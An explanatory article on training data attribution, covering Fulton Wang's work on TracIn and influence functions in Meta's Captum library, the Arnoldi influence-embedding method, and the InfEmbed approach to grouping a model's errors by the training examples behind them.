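# Fulton Wang's work on training data attribution, from Captum to Guide Labs

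## Fulton Wang and the question of which training examples matter

Fulton Wang is a machine learning researcher who has worked on training data attribution, the problem of estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training using a collection of examples, often millions. A model that detects hip fractures in X-rays might do well at the hospital that supplied its training images but badly at a new one. The old hospital's scanner may have left marks in the images that the model learned to use in its predictions, or the new hospital may see kinds of patients who were absent from the training data. Researchers use attribution to try to trace such errors to particular training images.

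The X-ray case comes from *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023). Wang, then at Meta, shared first authorship with Julius Adebayo, then at Prescient Design and Genentech. Its method groups a model's errors by the training data that influenced them. Wang also wrote attribution code for Captum, Meta's open-source library for interpreting PyTorch models.

Adebayo is the link to Guide Labs, a San Francisco company that builds language models designed to be understandable. In its launch post, Guide Labs described a model that specifies which training data most affected an output. *Guide Labs*, the company's profile on the site of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, gives 2023 as the founding year and lists Adebayo as the only founder. But Adebayo (2024) signs *Interpretable Intelligence* as co-founder and chief executive, and Çelebi (2026), in *New Steerling-8B model can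 trace every single word back to its training*, names Aya Abdelsalam Ismail as the other co-founder. No known source gives Wang a role at Guide Labs or dates there. Guide Labs lists the 2023 paper among its team's previous work, but Adebayo's authorship alone would explain that. The company's main technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), has nine authors, and Wang is not one of them.

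### Leaving one example out

The most direct way to find out whether a training example mattered is to retrain the model from scratch without it and measure how the behaviour in question changes. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and most attribution methods began as attempts to predict its result without actually retraining.

Scoring every example in a dataset of a million by retraining takes a million training runs on top of the original, and a single run of a large model can occupy many processors for weeks. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this typically infeasible and traces the usual substitute to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the branch of statistics that studies how much a few unusual data points can distort an estimate.

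The substitute uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The loss measures how wrong a model's output is on one example, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss low. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry shows how the loss changes if that parameter rises slightly. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. If you picture the loss as a landscape, the gradient is the slope at a point and the Hessian is the curvature, which distinguishes a narrow, steep-sided valley from a broad, nearly flat one.

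### Two scores that avoid retraining

Call the training example z′ and the test example z. In the form that Wang and colleagues take from a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang, the influence function is

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on an example and H is the Hessian of the average training loss, both at the model's final parameters.

The formula comes from working out what happens when the weight of z′ is reduced slightly. At the bottom of the valley the pulls of all the training examples cancel out, so reducing the weight of z′ shifts the lowest point. The shift is small where the valley is steep, because the other examples hold the parameters firmly in place, and large where it is flat. Multiplying the gradient of z′ by the inverse Hessian accounts for this curvature and gives the shift in the parameters per unit of weight removed. Taking the dot product with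 the gradient of z (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up) turns that shift into a change in the test loss. In an average over n examples each one has weight 1/n, so the predicted change from removing z′ altogether is I(z′, z) divided by n. The formula usually omits this division because it is the same for every training example and doesn't affect their ranking.

The argument assumes that the loss has one lowest point, that training reached it, that H has an inverse, and that the effect of removing a training example can be extrapolated linearly from the effect of a tiny change in its weight.

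TracIn, a method from 2020, drops the idea of a lowest point and follows the training run instead. When training takes a step on z′, it moves the parameters against the gradient of z′, by an amount that the learning rate η sets. If the gradients of z′ and z point in similar directions, the same step lowers the loss on z too, by roughly η times their dot product. TracIn adds up these reductions over checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

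TracIn(z′, z) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z′; θₜ) · ∇L(z; θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the parameters at checkpoint t. The score can be computed without a Hessian or a model trained to an optimum. It assumes that each step is small enough for the gradient to predict its effect, and that the saved checkpoints are representative of the training between them. It also measures something slightly different from leave-one-out retraining, because it adds up credit along the path that training actually took and doesn't account for how that path would have changed without the example.

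Both scores use the same sign convention. A training example with a large positive score is called a proponent because it lowers the loss on the test example, and one with a large negative score is called an opponent because it raises that loss. The label depends on the test example, so the same training image can be a proponent of one prediction and an opponent of another.

### A worked example with ten numbers

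In a simple example, a model is trained on ten numbers with a mean of 3, one of which is 12. Its only parameter, θ, is its guess for any new number, and its loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)². The mean minimises the average loss, so training gives θ = 3. The gradient of the loss on z is θ − z, and the Hessian is 1.

Without the 12, the other nine numbers add up to 18, so retraining gives a mean of 2. The influence function estimates the new mean from the full model. The gradient on the 12 is 3 − 12 = −9, and a tenth of that gives a predicted shift of −0.9, to 2.1. For a test value of 4, the gradient is 3 − 4 = −1, so the score is (−9) × (−1) = 9. A tenth of that gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.9, compared with a true rise of 1.5.

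| Test value | Loss with the 12 | Loss without it | True change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

The 12 pulls the guess up towards the 4 and away from the 1, so it is a proponent of the 4 and an opponent of the 1. The influence function gives the correct sign for both effects but not the correct size.

Most of the error for the 4 comes from treating the test loss as a straight line. The loss is a curve that steepens as the guess moves away from 4, so even a shift to 2.1 would have raised it by 1.305. That accounts for 0.405 of the missing 0.6. The remaining 0.195 arises because the guess moves to 2, not 2.1. The formula uses the curvature of all ten numbers, including the one being removed, so it divides the −9 by ten instead of nine. Both errors shrink quickly as the dataset grows. With a thousand numbers, still with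 a mean of 3 and including a 12, the predicted rise for the 4 would be 0.009 and the true rise about 0.00905.

TracIn's score can even have the opposite sign. Suppose we save two checkpoints, one at the start of training, where θ = 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, and one at the end, where θ is near 3 and the learning rate is 0.1. For the test value 1, the dot product at the start is (−12) × (−1) = 12, since both numbers would move the guess up from zero. At the end it is (−9) × 2 = −18. The weighted sum is 6 − 1.8 = 4.2, which makes the 12 a proponent of the 1. The first checkpoint dominates the sum because its learning rate was five times higher, and at that point the 12 was moving the guess towards 1. But the guess then went past 1 and ended up further from it than it began, so the score poorly predicts the effect of removing the 12.

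### What the scores estimate in a neural network

Training on the ten numbers always finds the one best answer, but a neural network's loss has many low points. Training begins from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data end in different models, and engineers often stop a run before the loss has settled at any low point. Kreer, Wu and colleagues also point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* that the Hessian of a large model is singular, so its inverse is undefined, because some directions are completely flat. A common workaround, called damping, adds a small constant along the matrix's diagonal.

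This randomness affects the scores. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and a related method, TRAK, all give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes. According to *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, the effect of a single example is often smaller than the noise from the random start and the random batches. If so, leave-one-out retraining is also an unreliable standard for checking the scores, because a single retrained model differs from the original for reasons unrelated to the missing example.

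Researchers have responded by asking what the scores measure instead. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) credits Bae and colleagues with an early answer, that in practice influence functions can track a "proximal" response. This is roughly how a model changes when an example is removed but the model is kept close to its current state. The quantity is meaningful even when the scores disagree with leave-one-out retraining. Two papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference took the question further, each changing it in a different way.

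*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) considers the case of someone who has downloaded a finished model but has neither its checkpoints nor the means to retrain it. That person can't find out what a training example contributed, so the paper instead measures sensitivity, or how much the finished model responds to the example's presence. Its gold standard is further training. This method trains the finished model a little more on the full dataset, does the same from the same starting point with one example left out, and compares the two results on a test example, averaging over different random orderings of the data. Training on the full dataset serves as a control, because a model that hasn't fully converged keeps changing even when no example is left out.

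The familiar scores approximate this procedure. If the extra training is brief, a first-order approximation reduces the comparison to a dot product of gradients, which is TracIn with only the last checkpoint. Keeping the curvature term as well gives the influence function with damping. The derivation doesn't require the loss to have a single lowest point or the model to have reached one, although the standard formula omits a correction for models that haven't.

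Wei and colleagues tested the approximations by running the further training itself. They used four tabular datasets with small networks, a ResNet-9 network on the CIFAR-10 images, and the language model BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. They left out training examples one at a time, 100 for each tabular dataset and 50 for each of the other two, and averaged the results over 100 random orderings, which took 5,000 runs for the image model alone. For each test example, they compared the true sensitivities with the scores from each of eight methods using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

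The plain dot product was at first among the methods that most closely matched further training, but the match weakened as training continued. Influence functions held steady or improved, but in the training that was run they never matched the dot product at its best. This was surprising because earlier comparisons based on retraining had generally favoured them. Similarities were much lower throughout for the image and text models, and Wei and colleagues concede that the methods may not resemble further training there at all. The networks were small by current standards because the gold standard requires so much computation. Still, the drop in similarity from tables to images and text is not encouraging for anyone hoping to use the scores on larger models.

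The second paper is more favorable to influence functions. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) keep retraining as the target but treat its result as a distribution of possible models, since training on the same dataset can produce different models. An example's influence is then how much the distribution of outcomes would change if the example were missing. This could be measured by the difference in averages, the increase in spread, or a distance between the whole distributions. On this view, an example can matter without changing the average, for instance by making the outcome less predictable from run to run.

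The argument for influence functions relies on unrolled differentiation, a more computationally demanding method that tracks, at each training step, how the current parameters would differ if z′ had slightly less weight. At each step, the curvature of the loss changes this difference, and the gradient of z′ adds to it if z′ is in the batch. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that when training settles into any one of possibly many local minima, the difference converges to the influence function, plus a leftover part in the flat directions. Shifting each model in a collection of trained models by its own influence function, divided by the size of the dataset, therefore gives approximately the collection that retraining without z′ would have produced.

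Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that fixing the random seed, which makes training deterministic again, doesn't solve the problem with asking about a single model. With a fixed batch size, deleting one example can change the step at which later examples appear, and training is chaotic enough that this small change can lead to a different minimum. An influence function describes only how the current minimum moves, so it can't predict the jump. In the researchers' experiments, influence functions did better on downstream tasks when used to predict distributions than when used to predict fixed-seed runs.

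The proof requires that learning rates shrink on a suitable schedule, that the run converge, and that the removed example not pull in a direction where the loss is flat, or the tally grows without limit. The influence function ignores the leftover part in the flat directions, which depends on the history of the run and may never settle. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, built their method around the observation that finished models often haven't converged. Their results still lend the distributional reading some support, because averaging over more random orderings brought further training closer to the scores in every case, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20 orderings.

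Wang's 2023 paper predates both and uses the older definition, in which a score approximates the change in test loss after retraining without the example. It computes the score from the final checkpoint alone. Under either later account, such a score is better justified as a measure of how the finished model responds to an example, or of how a population of retrained models would shift, than as a prediction of a single retraining run's result.

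## The influence methods in Captum and what they cost to run

Captum works with models built in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. The project's own description, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, lists many methods for estimating which parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, contributed to a prediction. The influence tools instead look for the training examples behind a prediction. Going by the release dates in piwheels' *captum*, TracIn was added in version 0.5.0 in March 2022, a revision followed in version 0.6.0 that December, and influence functions were added in version 0.8.0 in March 2025.

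One of Wang's contributions in the commit record is *update tracin influence API*, which changed how users pass test data to the TracIn classes. The old interface took a test batch's inputs and labels as separate arguments. Wang gave test batches the same format as training batches, which held both together, with the labels last. This also allowed later versions to accept a whole test dataset. The account 99warriors (2022) submitted the change as pull request 1072 and revised it between 21 November and 19 December, and it went out in version 0.6.0 on 27 December.

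The influence functions came as two classes, NaiveInfluenceFunction and ArnoldiInfluenceFunction. Wang added the first in pull request 1214, *add NaiveInfluenceFunction*, and described both in the commit message. The second was pull request 1187. Wang says the work was split only to make it easier to review, so Wang probably wrote the second class too, but this commit establishes authorship only of the first. *Influence Embeddings*, adebayoj's code page for the 2023 paper on clustering errors, identifies the Arnoldi class as the paper's original method.

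### Three versions of TracIn

The basic class, TracInCP, computes TracIn scores using gradients from every layer of the network or from layers the user chooses. With a million training examples and five checkpoints, scoring one test example requires computing five million training gradients. This is slower in PyTorch because it normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch, while TracIn needs a separate gradient for each example. Captum's documentation for these classes, *Influential Examples*, describes a shortcut for recovering the separate gradients, but it works only for linear layers and two-dimensional convolutions.

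TracInCPFast considers only the network's last fully connected layer, where the arithmetic simplifies. Let x be the layer's input and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Each weight connects one input to one output, and its gradient is the product of the matching entries of x and g. A layer with 512 inputs and 1,000 outputs therefore has 512,000 gradient entries, all made from only 1,512 numbers. With a prime marking the training example, the dot product of two such gradients is

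Σᵢⱼ (gᵢxⱼ)(g′ᵢx′ⱼ) = (xᵀx′)(gᵀg′)

The code multiplies two short dot products by each other and by the learning rate. According to Captum's source code, the result is exactly what ordinary backpropagation would give for that layer, so any loss of accuracy comes from ignoring the other layers.

That loss can be large. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues scrambled the translations in 256 of 4,096 sentence pairs from the training data of a German-English translation model. They then ranked all the pairs by self-influence, an example's influence on itself, which tends to be high for mislabelled data. Their best method using all layers had an average precision of 54.4, where 100 means that all the scrambled pairs came first and a random order would get about 6. Average precision fell to 28.5 when they used only the last three layers of the decoder,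 the part of the network that produces the translation. But with an image model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, restricting the same method to the top layers slightly improved the results. The last layer may be enough for some models, but users can't assume it is for theirs.

TracInCPFast still compares each test example with the whole training set. The third class, TracInCPFastRandProj, computes a vector for each training example in advance and stores the vectors in an index for nearest-neighbour search. According to Captum's notes for version 0.5.0, finding proponents or opponents then takes constant time, regardless of the dataset's size. According to the same notes, this class is not recommended for finding mislabelled data. That task requires every example's self-influence, so a fast search for a few neighbours doesn't help.

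The index requires each score to be a single dot product between two vectors. The factored form multiplies two dot products at each checkpoint and then adds the results, so the index has to store the full gradients instead. For a million examples at five checkpoints, with 4 bytes per number, the factors would take about 30 GB. The full gradients, at 512,000 numbers each, would take about 10 TB.

Random projection shortens the gradient vectors by multiplying each one by a random matrix, which preserves dot products on average but adds noise. With 100 dimensions per checkpoint, each example needs 500 numbers, and the million examples fit in 2 GB. The noise matters most for weak connections. After a plain Gaussian projection to 100 dimensions, the estimated cosine similarity of two unrelated gradients varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A true similarity of 0.8 would still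 stand out. But among a million unrelated training examples, about 1,350 would by chance appear to have a similarity above 0.3, making a real proponent at that level hard to identify.

### Replacing the Hessian with its leading eigenvectors

Influence functions also need the inverse of the Hessian, which has one row and one column for every parameter. For a network with 8.9 million parameters, the matrix would have about 79 trillion entries and occupy 317 TB. NaiveInfluenceFunction builds the full matrix, which limits it to small models or small parts of large ones. The matrix takes 400 MB for 10,000 parameters and 40 GB for 100,000. Wang presents it as a slow, exact implementation for checking faster ones.

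In their 2017 paper, Koh and Liang avoided computing the full Hessian, H, by using Hessian-vector products. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, and PyTorch can compute it without constructing H. Their procedure, LiSSA, uses many such products to approximate the inverse Hessian multiplied by one gradient, then starts again for the next gradient. Wang estimates that calculating a score this way takes products involving around 10,000 examples.

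Schioppa and colleagues at Google Research developed a method that does this work once and reuses the result. It finds the Hessian's leading eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The eigenvalue is the amount of stretching, and a large one means the loss curves sharply in that direction.

Arnoldi iteration starts with a random direction and multiplies it by the Hessian, which pulls it towards the most sharply curved directions. It then subtracts any overlap with the earlier vectors, rescales the result to length 1, and multiplies again. After about 200 rounds it has 200 perpendicular directions, which together tend to contain the leading eigenvectors. A 200-by-200 matrix can represent the Hessian within this smaller space, and ordinary linear algebra finds that matrix's eigenvectors. The code keeps the 50 with the largest eigenvalues and converts them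 back into directions in the space of model parameters. For the 8.9-million-parameter network, 100 eigenvectors would take only 3.6 GB.

Let M be the matrix whose columns are these eigenvectors, and let λ be the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues. The approximate inverse is then Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ. Wang's 2023 paper divides this evenly between the two examples by using the factor Mλ^(−1/2), which gives each example a short vector called an influence embedding:

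μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z)

I(z′, z) ≈ μ(z′) · μ(z)

A million embeddings of 50 numbers each take 200 MB. Scoring a new test example against all of them requires one gradient, one multiplication by the stored factor and a million short dot products. The square root requires positive eigenvalues, but some can be negative if training stopped at a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Schioppa and colleagues found negative eigenvalues for their fine-tuned image model and kept only the positive ones.

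Wang's commit message gives a different, incorrect formula for the factor. It describes R as a tall, narrow matrix with RRᵀ ≈ H⁻¹, but then defines it, in the notation used here, as Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ. That matrix is square, and multiplying it by its own transpose squares the inverse eigenvalues. For eigenvalues of 100 and 4, the correct weights are 0.01 and 0.25, so the second direction should count 25 times as much as the first, but under this formula it would count 625 times as much. Captum's release notes for version 0.8.0 repeat the error.

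The error is probably only in the description, because Wang's tests would catch it in the code. Some use linear regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic and the correct influence scores can be derived algebraically. One of these checks that NaiveInfluenceFunction matches the correct scores when it uses the complete inverse, and another does the same for the Arnoldi class with many eigenvectors. Other tests compare the two classes on a small two-layer network, before and after training. The classes should agree there if they keep the same few eigenvectors.

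These tests check that the code computes the formula correctly, not whether the formula predicts the effect of retraining. The earlier example with ten numbers is the simplest form of linear regression, and its scores would pass such a test even though they differ in size from the true effects.

### How much faster the Arnoldi method is

Schioppa and colleagues timed the methods on an 800,000-parameter network they had trained on handwritten digits, a fifth of which had random labels. The task was again to find the mislabelled examples by self-influence.

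| Method | Scoring time (seconds) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 iterations | 4,900 | 95.0 |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 42 | 98.7 |
| Random projection, 100 dimensions | 1.9 | 93.9 |
| Arnoldi, 100 eigenvectors | 1.9 | 92.9 |
| Arnoldi, 10 eigenvectors | 0.2 | 84.0 |

The Arnoldi times leave out the initial search for eigenvectors, which took about six minutes. The search takes longer for larger models, and took 15 hours for an image model with 300 million parameters on one four-core TPU, Google's machine learning chip. But it only has to be done once, whereas LiSSA repeats its computation for every example.

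Using the Hessian did not help on this task. Random projection, which ignores curvature, did slightly better than Arnoldi at the same speed, and TracIn did best. Arnoldi did better than random projection on translation, scoring 54.4 on the scrambled sentences with 20 eigenvectors, compared with 28.0 for random projection to 20 dimensions. Schioppa and colleagues then used self-influence to clean a noisy collection of 100 million sentence pairs, keeping the 10% with the lowest scores. A model trained on that 10% scored 30.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 28.6 for the 10% selected using random projection and 17.8 for the full collection.

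### The flat directions that Arnoldi discards

One objection to keeping only the largest eigenvalues is that the inverse Hessian gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest ones. Suppose a Hessian has eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01, and two gradients each have a component of 1 along all three eigenvectors. The inverse weights the three directions by 0.01, 1 and 100, so the full score is 101.01. Discarding the smallest eigenvalue reduces the score to 1.01.

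Wang's commit message gives the usual reply, that inverting small eigenvalues causes numerical problems. The Hessian is estimated from a sample of the data, so its eigenvalues contain errors. An error of 0.005 hardly affects an eigenvalue of 100, but it could turn an eigenvalue of 0.01 into 0.005 or 0.015, which changes the weight (the inverse of the eigenvalue) from 100 to 200 or 67. Schioppa and colleagues show that, if the noise is the same in all directions, the variance it causes along an eigenvector grows with the inverse square of the eigenvalue. They also cite earlier evidence that gradient updates tend to line up with the leading eigenvectors during training. If so, real gradients have smaller components in the flat directions than the example assumes, and dropping those directions loses less.

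Their experiments partly support this reply. On a network with only 3,000 parameters, they could calculate the exact Hessian, and Arnoldi with enough eigenvectors found mislabelled digits better than the exact inverse did. They attribute this to eigenvalues close to zero. But they also tried keeping the smallest eigenvalues on the larger digit network, which raised average precision from 84.0 to 91.9 with 10 eigenvectors and made almost no difference with 100. They rejected the idea partly because it made the search 50 times slower. That is a good practical reason, but the result with 10 eigenvectors suggests that the flat directions contain useful information.

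Stronger evidence comes from comparing scores with retraining. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASTRA for this purpose. (The first author is Andrew Wang of the University of Toronto, not Fulton Wang.) ASTRA combines two older approximations. EK-FAC handles each layer separately and assumes a simple structure within it, so it takes little computation, but more computation can't remove its errors. The iterations behind LiSSA eventually approach the right answer, but they progress slowly in flat directions and can need thousands of steps. ASTRA uses EK-FAC to rescale each step, which makes progress more even, so it needs only hundreds of steps.

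Andrew Wang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual retraining outcomes. ASTRA's influence functions reached about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores from several trained models often raised this to 0.6. On a convolutional network, the averaged version reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. They restricted the calculation to directions with different amounts of curvature and found that the low-curvature directions were essential for good estimates.

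This is a serious problem for a method that keeps 50 leading eigenvectors if the goal is to predict retraining. It also weakens the argument for discarding small eigenvalues to keep the calculation numerically stable, because ASTRA controls them with damping instead. In the example above, a damping constant of 0.01 would cut the weight of the flattest direction from 100 to 50 and keep it in the score. The evidence about Captum is indirect, however, because the experiment removed directions from ASTRA's own calculation and didn't measure how much the Arnoldi class loses.

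ASTRA is accurate, but each new test example needs its own run of iterations, followed by a comparison with the gradient of every training example. Influence embeddings avoid both steps, which matters when comparing thousands of errors at once. Adebayo's code page now recommends a separate package, InfEmbed, which offers a faster version of the Arnoldi method, KFAC (a simpler relative of EK-FAC), and a baseline that uses only gradients.

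Kreer and colleagues' Bayesian influence function avoids the Hessian. It starts from the trained model and takes many small, noisy training steps, with a pull that keeps the parameters near where they began. At each sampled point, it records the loss on every training and test example. A training example counts as a proponent of a test example if their losses tend to rise and fall together. To a first approximation, the result equals the damped influence function, but it also reflects features of the loss that a Hessian can't represent.

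This method requires no search for eigenvectors and works with any differentiable network, while EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers. Sampling takes most of the computation, since a thousand samples and a million training examples would require a billion loss evaluations. Kreer and colleagues therefore recommend their method for small numbers of test examples, or for scoring individual words and word fragments, and consider EK-FAC more efficient when many queries can share its set-up computation. They also acknowledge that the sampling may be biased and that there is no rigorous way to choose the strength of the pull, though the meaning of the score partly depends on it.

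### Attribution for a seven-billion-parameter model

Even the Arnoldi method becomes unwieldy at seven billion parameters, because each of the 200 directions it builds in parameter space would take 28 GB, for a total of 5.6 TB. Bergson, a newer attribution package, instead offers KFAC, EK-FAC and other approximations to the Hessian, which its documentation describes in *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*.

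Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used Bergson to study OLMo3-7B, a language model whose training data is public. They wanted to know which kinds of text support social reasoning, such as interpreting others' emotions and intentions, and which support reasoning about science. Ai2, which built the model, reports in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026) that the training data contains about 1.26 billion documents. That was too many to analyse individually, so the researchers sampled 5.68 million, less than half a percent. The study still used about 37,000 hours of GPU time, equivalent to running one GPU for more than four years.

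Matlin and colleagues found the scores for individual documents too noisy to show which parts of the data supported which abilities. They sorted the documents into 576 groups by topic and format and averaged the scores of up to 10,000 documents in each group. If the errors are independent, averaging 10,000 scores reduces the noise a hundredfold. But the averages describe a kind of text, such as literature in a customer-support format, rather than particular documents.

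They checked the averages by making the model unlearn the documents that the scores had flagged, then comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from unlearning random documents on the same topic. The results clearly supported the scores on one of four benchmarks, the social reasoning test SocialIQA, where unlearning the flagged documents lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more. On two tests of factual knowledge, the extra drop was about 0.2 points, with confidence intervals that included zero. On a science reasoning test, unlearning the random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

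Smaller studies had similar trouble with individual documents. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examined how Wikipedia edits affect a model's values and found that its scores depended on the order of the documents in fine-tuning. Its researchers repeated the training with five random seeds and trusted a document's rank only if it recurred in a substantial fraction of them. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, researchers trained 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. Each model had only 67 million parameters, and the researchers considered the same check infeasible for larger models on their budget. They also warn that scores for single sentences can miss redundancy, because removing one of several sentences that teach the same thing may change nothing, while removing all of them has a clear effect.

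Researchers also disagree about whether gradients are worth the computation for language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reviews some benchmarks on which BM25, a standard keyword search formula, beats gradient-based methods, and others on which it loses to them. The benchmarks use different training data, queries and tasks, so it is unclear why the results conflict. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticises earlier studies of language models for not verifying that high-scoring examples have the property under investigation. It proposes a more controlled test, in which researchers first separate the training texts that contain a chosen property from those that don't, then check whether influence functions find the texts that contain it.

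## Grouping a model's errors by the training data behind them

A list of proponents and opponents explains only one prediction, so it is little help when a model has made several hundred mistakes. InfEmbed, the method in Wang and Adebayo's 2023 paper with Sarah Tan, Diego Garcia-Olano and Narine Kokhlikyan, uses influence scores to sort the mistakes into groups. Wang and colleagues presented an early version as a talk at an ICLR workshop that year, and the full paper appeared at NeurIPS a few months later.

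Researchers call this task slice discovery, where a slice is a group of test examples. A good method finds slices on which the model does badly and whose errors share a cause. The second requirement is harder to meet. It is easy to collect 50 misclassified X-rays, but if the model got each one wrong for a different reason, the collection doesn't help researchers decide what to fix.

Earlier methods mostly grouped examples that a neural network represents similarly. Domino, a leading method from 2022, represents images using CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with captions. Wang and colleagues instead call a slice, or group of examples, coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason", and they look for that reason in the training data.

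### Defining a shared cause

For each test example z, the paper defines an influence explanation, E(z), which lists every training example's influence score on z. Two test examples have similar explanations if the same training examples help both and the same ones harm both. The ideal partition of the test set would minimise the total squared distance between explanations within each slice.

With a million training examples, each explanation contains a million numbers. InfEmbed therefore clusters influence embeddings, the short vectors μ(z) that the Arnoldi method produces. Lemma 1 in the paper justifies the substitution:

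‖E(zᵢ) − E(zⱼ)‖² ≤ C ‖μ(zᵢ) − μ(zⱼ)‖²

The proof uses the fact that each influence score is a dot product of two embeddings. The scores of training example z′ₙ on the two test examples therefore differ by μ(z′ₙ) · (μ(zᵢ) − μ(zⱼ)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this difference is at most ‖μ(z′ₙ)‖² ‖μ(zᵢ) − μ(zⱼ)‖². Summing this bound over the training set gives the lemma, with C = Σₙ ‖μ(z′ₙ)‖², which is the same for every pair of test examples.

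So test examples with close embeddings must have close explanations, at least as measured by the approximate scores. But the bound can be loose. Suppose 99 training examples have the embedding (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), which makes C equal to 100. If two test embeddings differ by 1 in the first coordinate, 99 scores change and the squared distance between the explanations is 99, whereas a difference of 1 in the second coordinate changes only one score and gives a squared distance of 1. Clustering the embeddings treats these two differences between embeddings as equal.

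An exact version is possible because the squared distance between two explanations equals dᵀSd, where d is the difference between the embeddings and S is the sum of μ(z′)μ(z′)ᵀ over the training set. With embeddings of 100 numbers, S is only a 100-by-100 matrix, and multiplying each embedding by the square root of S before clustering would minimise the original objective. But computing S would require a gradient for every training example, whereas InfEmbed can form its slices after estimating the Hessian from a sample.

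### How InfEmbed forms slices

InfEmbed applies K-means clustering to the embeddings of all the test examples, including those the model got right. K-means starts with K centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps. Wang and colleagues found that rescaling the centres to a standard length in each round helped, perhaps by reducing the effect of outliers. They generally used 500 Arnoldi iterations and embeddings of 100 numbers. The clustering is almost instantaneous, so nearly all the computation goes into the Hessian.

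Nothing in this procedure searches for errors directly. They separate from the correct predictions because of how gradients behave, which is easiest to see in a model's last layer. With the usual loss for classification, the dot product of two examples' gradients there is

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′

where x is the layer's input, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose a model sees two photos of sidewinders, a type of rattlesnake, and gives each a 10% chance of being a sidewinder and a 90% chance of being a horned viper. For both photos, y − p is (0.9, −0.9), so the first factor is 1.62. For a sidewinder that the model identifies with 99% confidence, y − p is (0.01, −0.01), and the first factor with either error is only 0.018. Confident correct predictions therefore have tiny gradients and cluster near zero, while errors with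 the same true and predicted classes tend to group together if their inputs are also similar. Domino encourages similar grouping through an extra term, but the user has to tune its weight.

Using the true label means that a slice can collect the model's failures on some kind of image while leaving out similar images that it classified correctly. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes a finding by Johnson and colleagues that automatically discovered slices can mislead people into thinking a model fails on some concept, when it often does no worse than usual on the full set of examples of that concept. The finding concerns slice discovery in general, but InfEmbed seems particularly prone to this problem.

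Users of InfEmbed must also choose the number of slices, K, which is hard to do in advance. With a variant called InfEmbed-Rule, users instead define a bad slice, such as one with at least 25 examples and an accuracy of 40% or less. The algorithm starts with the whole test set. It returns any group that meets the definition, without splitting it further, and discards any group with fewer than 25 examples. It splits every other group into three with K-means and checks each part in the same way.

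### Finding a slice's opponents

InfEmbed finds the training examples that harm a slice most by first adding up the embeddings of the slice's members. The dot product of this sum with a training example's embedding is that example's total influence on the slice. The examples with the most negative totals are the slice's opponents, and Wang and colleagues treat them as the root cause of the errors.

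Suppose the training set in the snake example includes a horned viper that the model gives a 40% chance of being a sidewinder. Its y − p is (−0.4, 0.4), so the first factor is −0.72 when this viper is paired with each misclassified sidewinder. The strongest opponents in the last layer therefore tend to be difficult examples of the class that the model wrongly chose.

A training example's total influence on a slice can be close to zero even if it harms half the slice and helps the other half. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case in *Groups Don't Move as One*, the total influence of a group of training examples on one test example. They took random tenths of a set of handwritten digits and divided each into two clusters by influence. In one tenth they examined closely, the two clusters had opposite effects on the loss for several digits. Across three models, the total also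 tended to be less accurate for groups whose individual scores varied more. Effects should cancel less within InfEmbed's slices because their members have similar embeddings, but that depends on how tight the clusters are.

### Tests with known errors

The largest test used dcbench, a collection of 1,235 models trained on data altered to cause errors in a known slice. The alterations made a class rare, introduced a misleading correlation, or gave some examples wrong labels. The score is the proportion of the top ten examples in a discovered slice that belong to the known slice. The table gives InfEmbed's score first and Domino's second.

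| Data | Rare class | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.65 vs 0.40 | 0.55 vs 0.45 | 0.67 vs 0.60 |
| Medical images | 0.57 vs 0.39 | 0.62 vs 0.60 | 0.73 vs 0.58 |
| Medical time series | 0.64 vs 0.60 | 0.65 vs 0.55 | 0.81 vs 0.90 |

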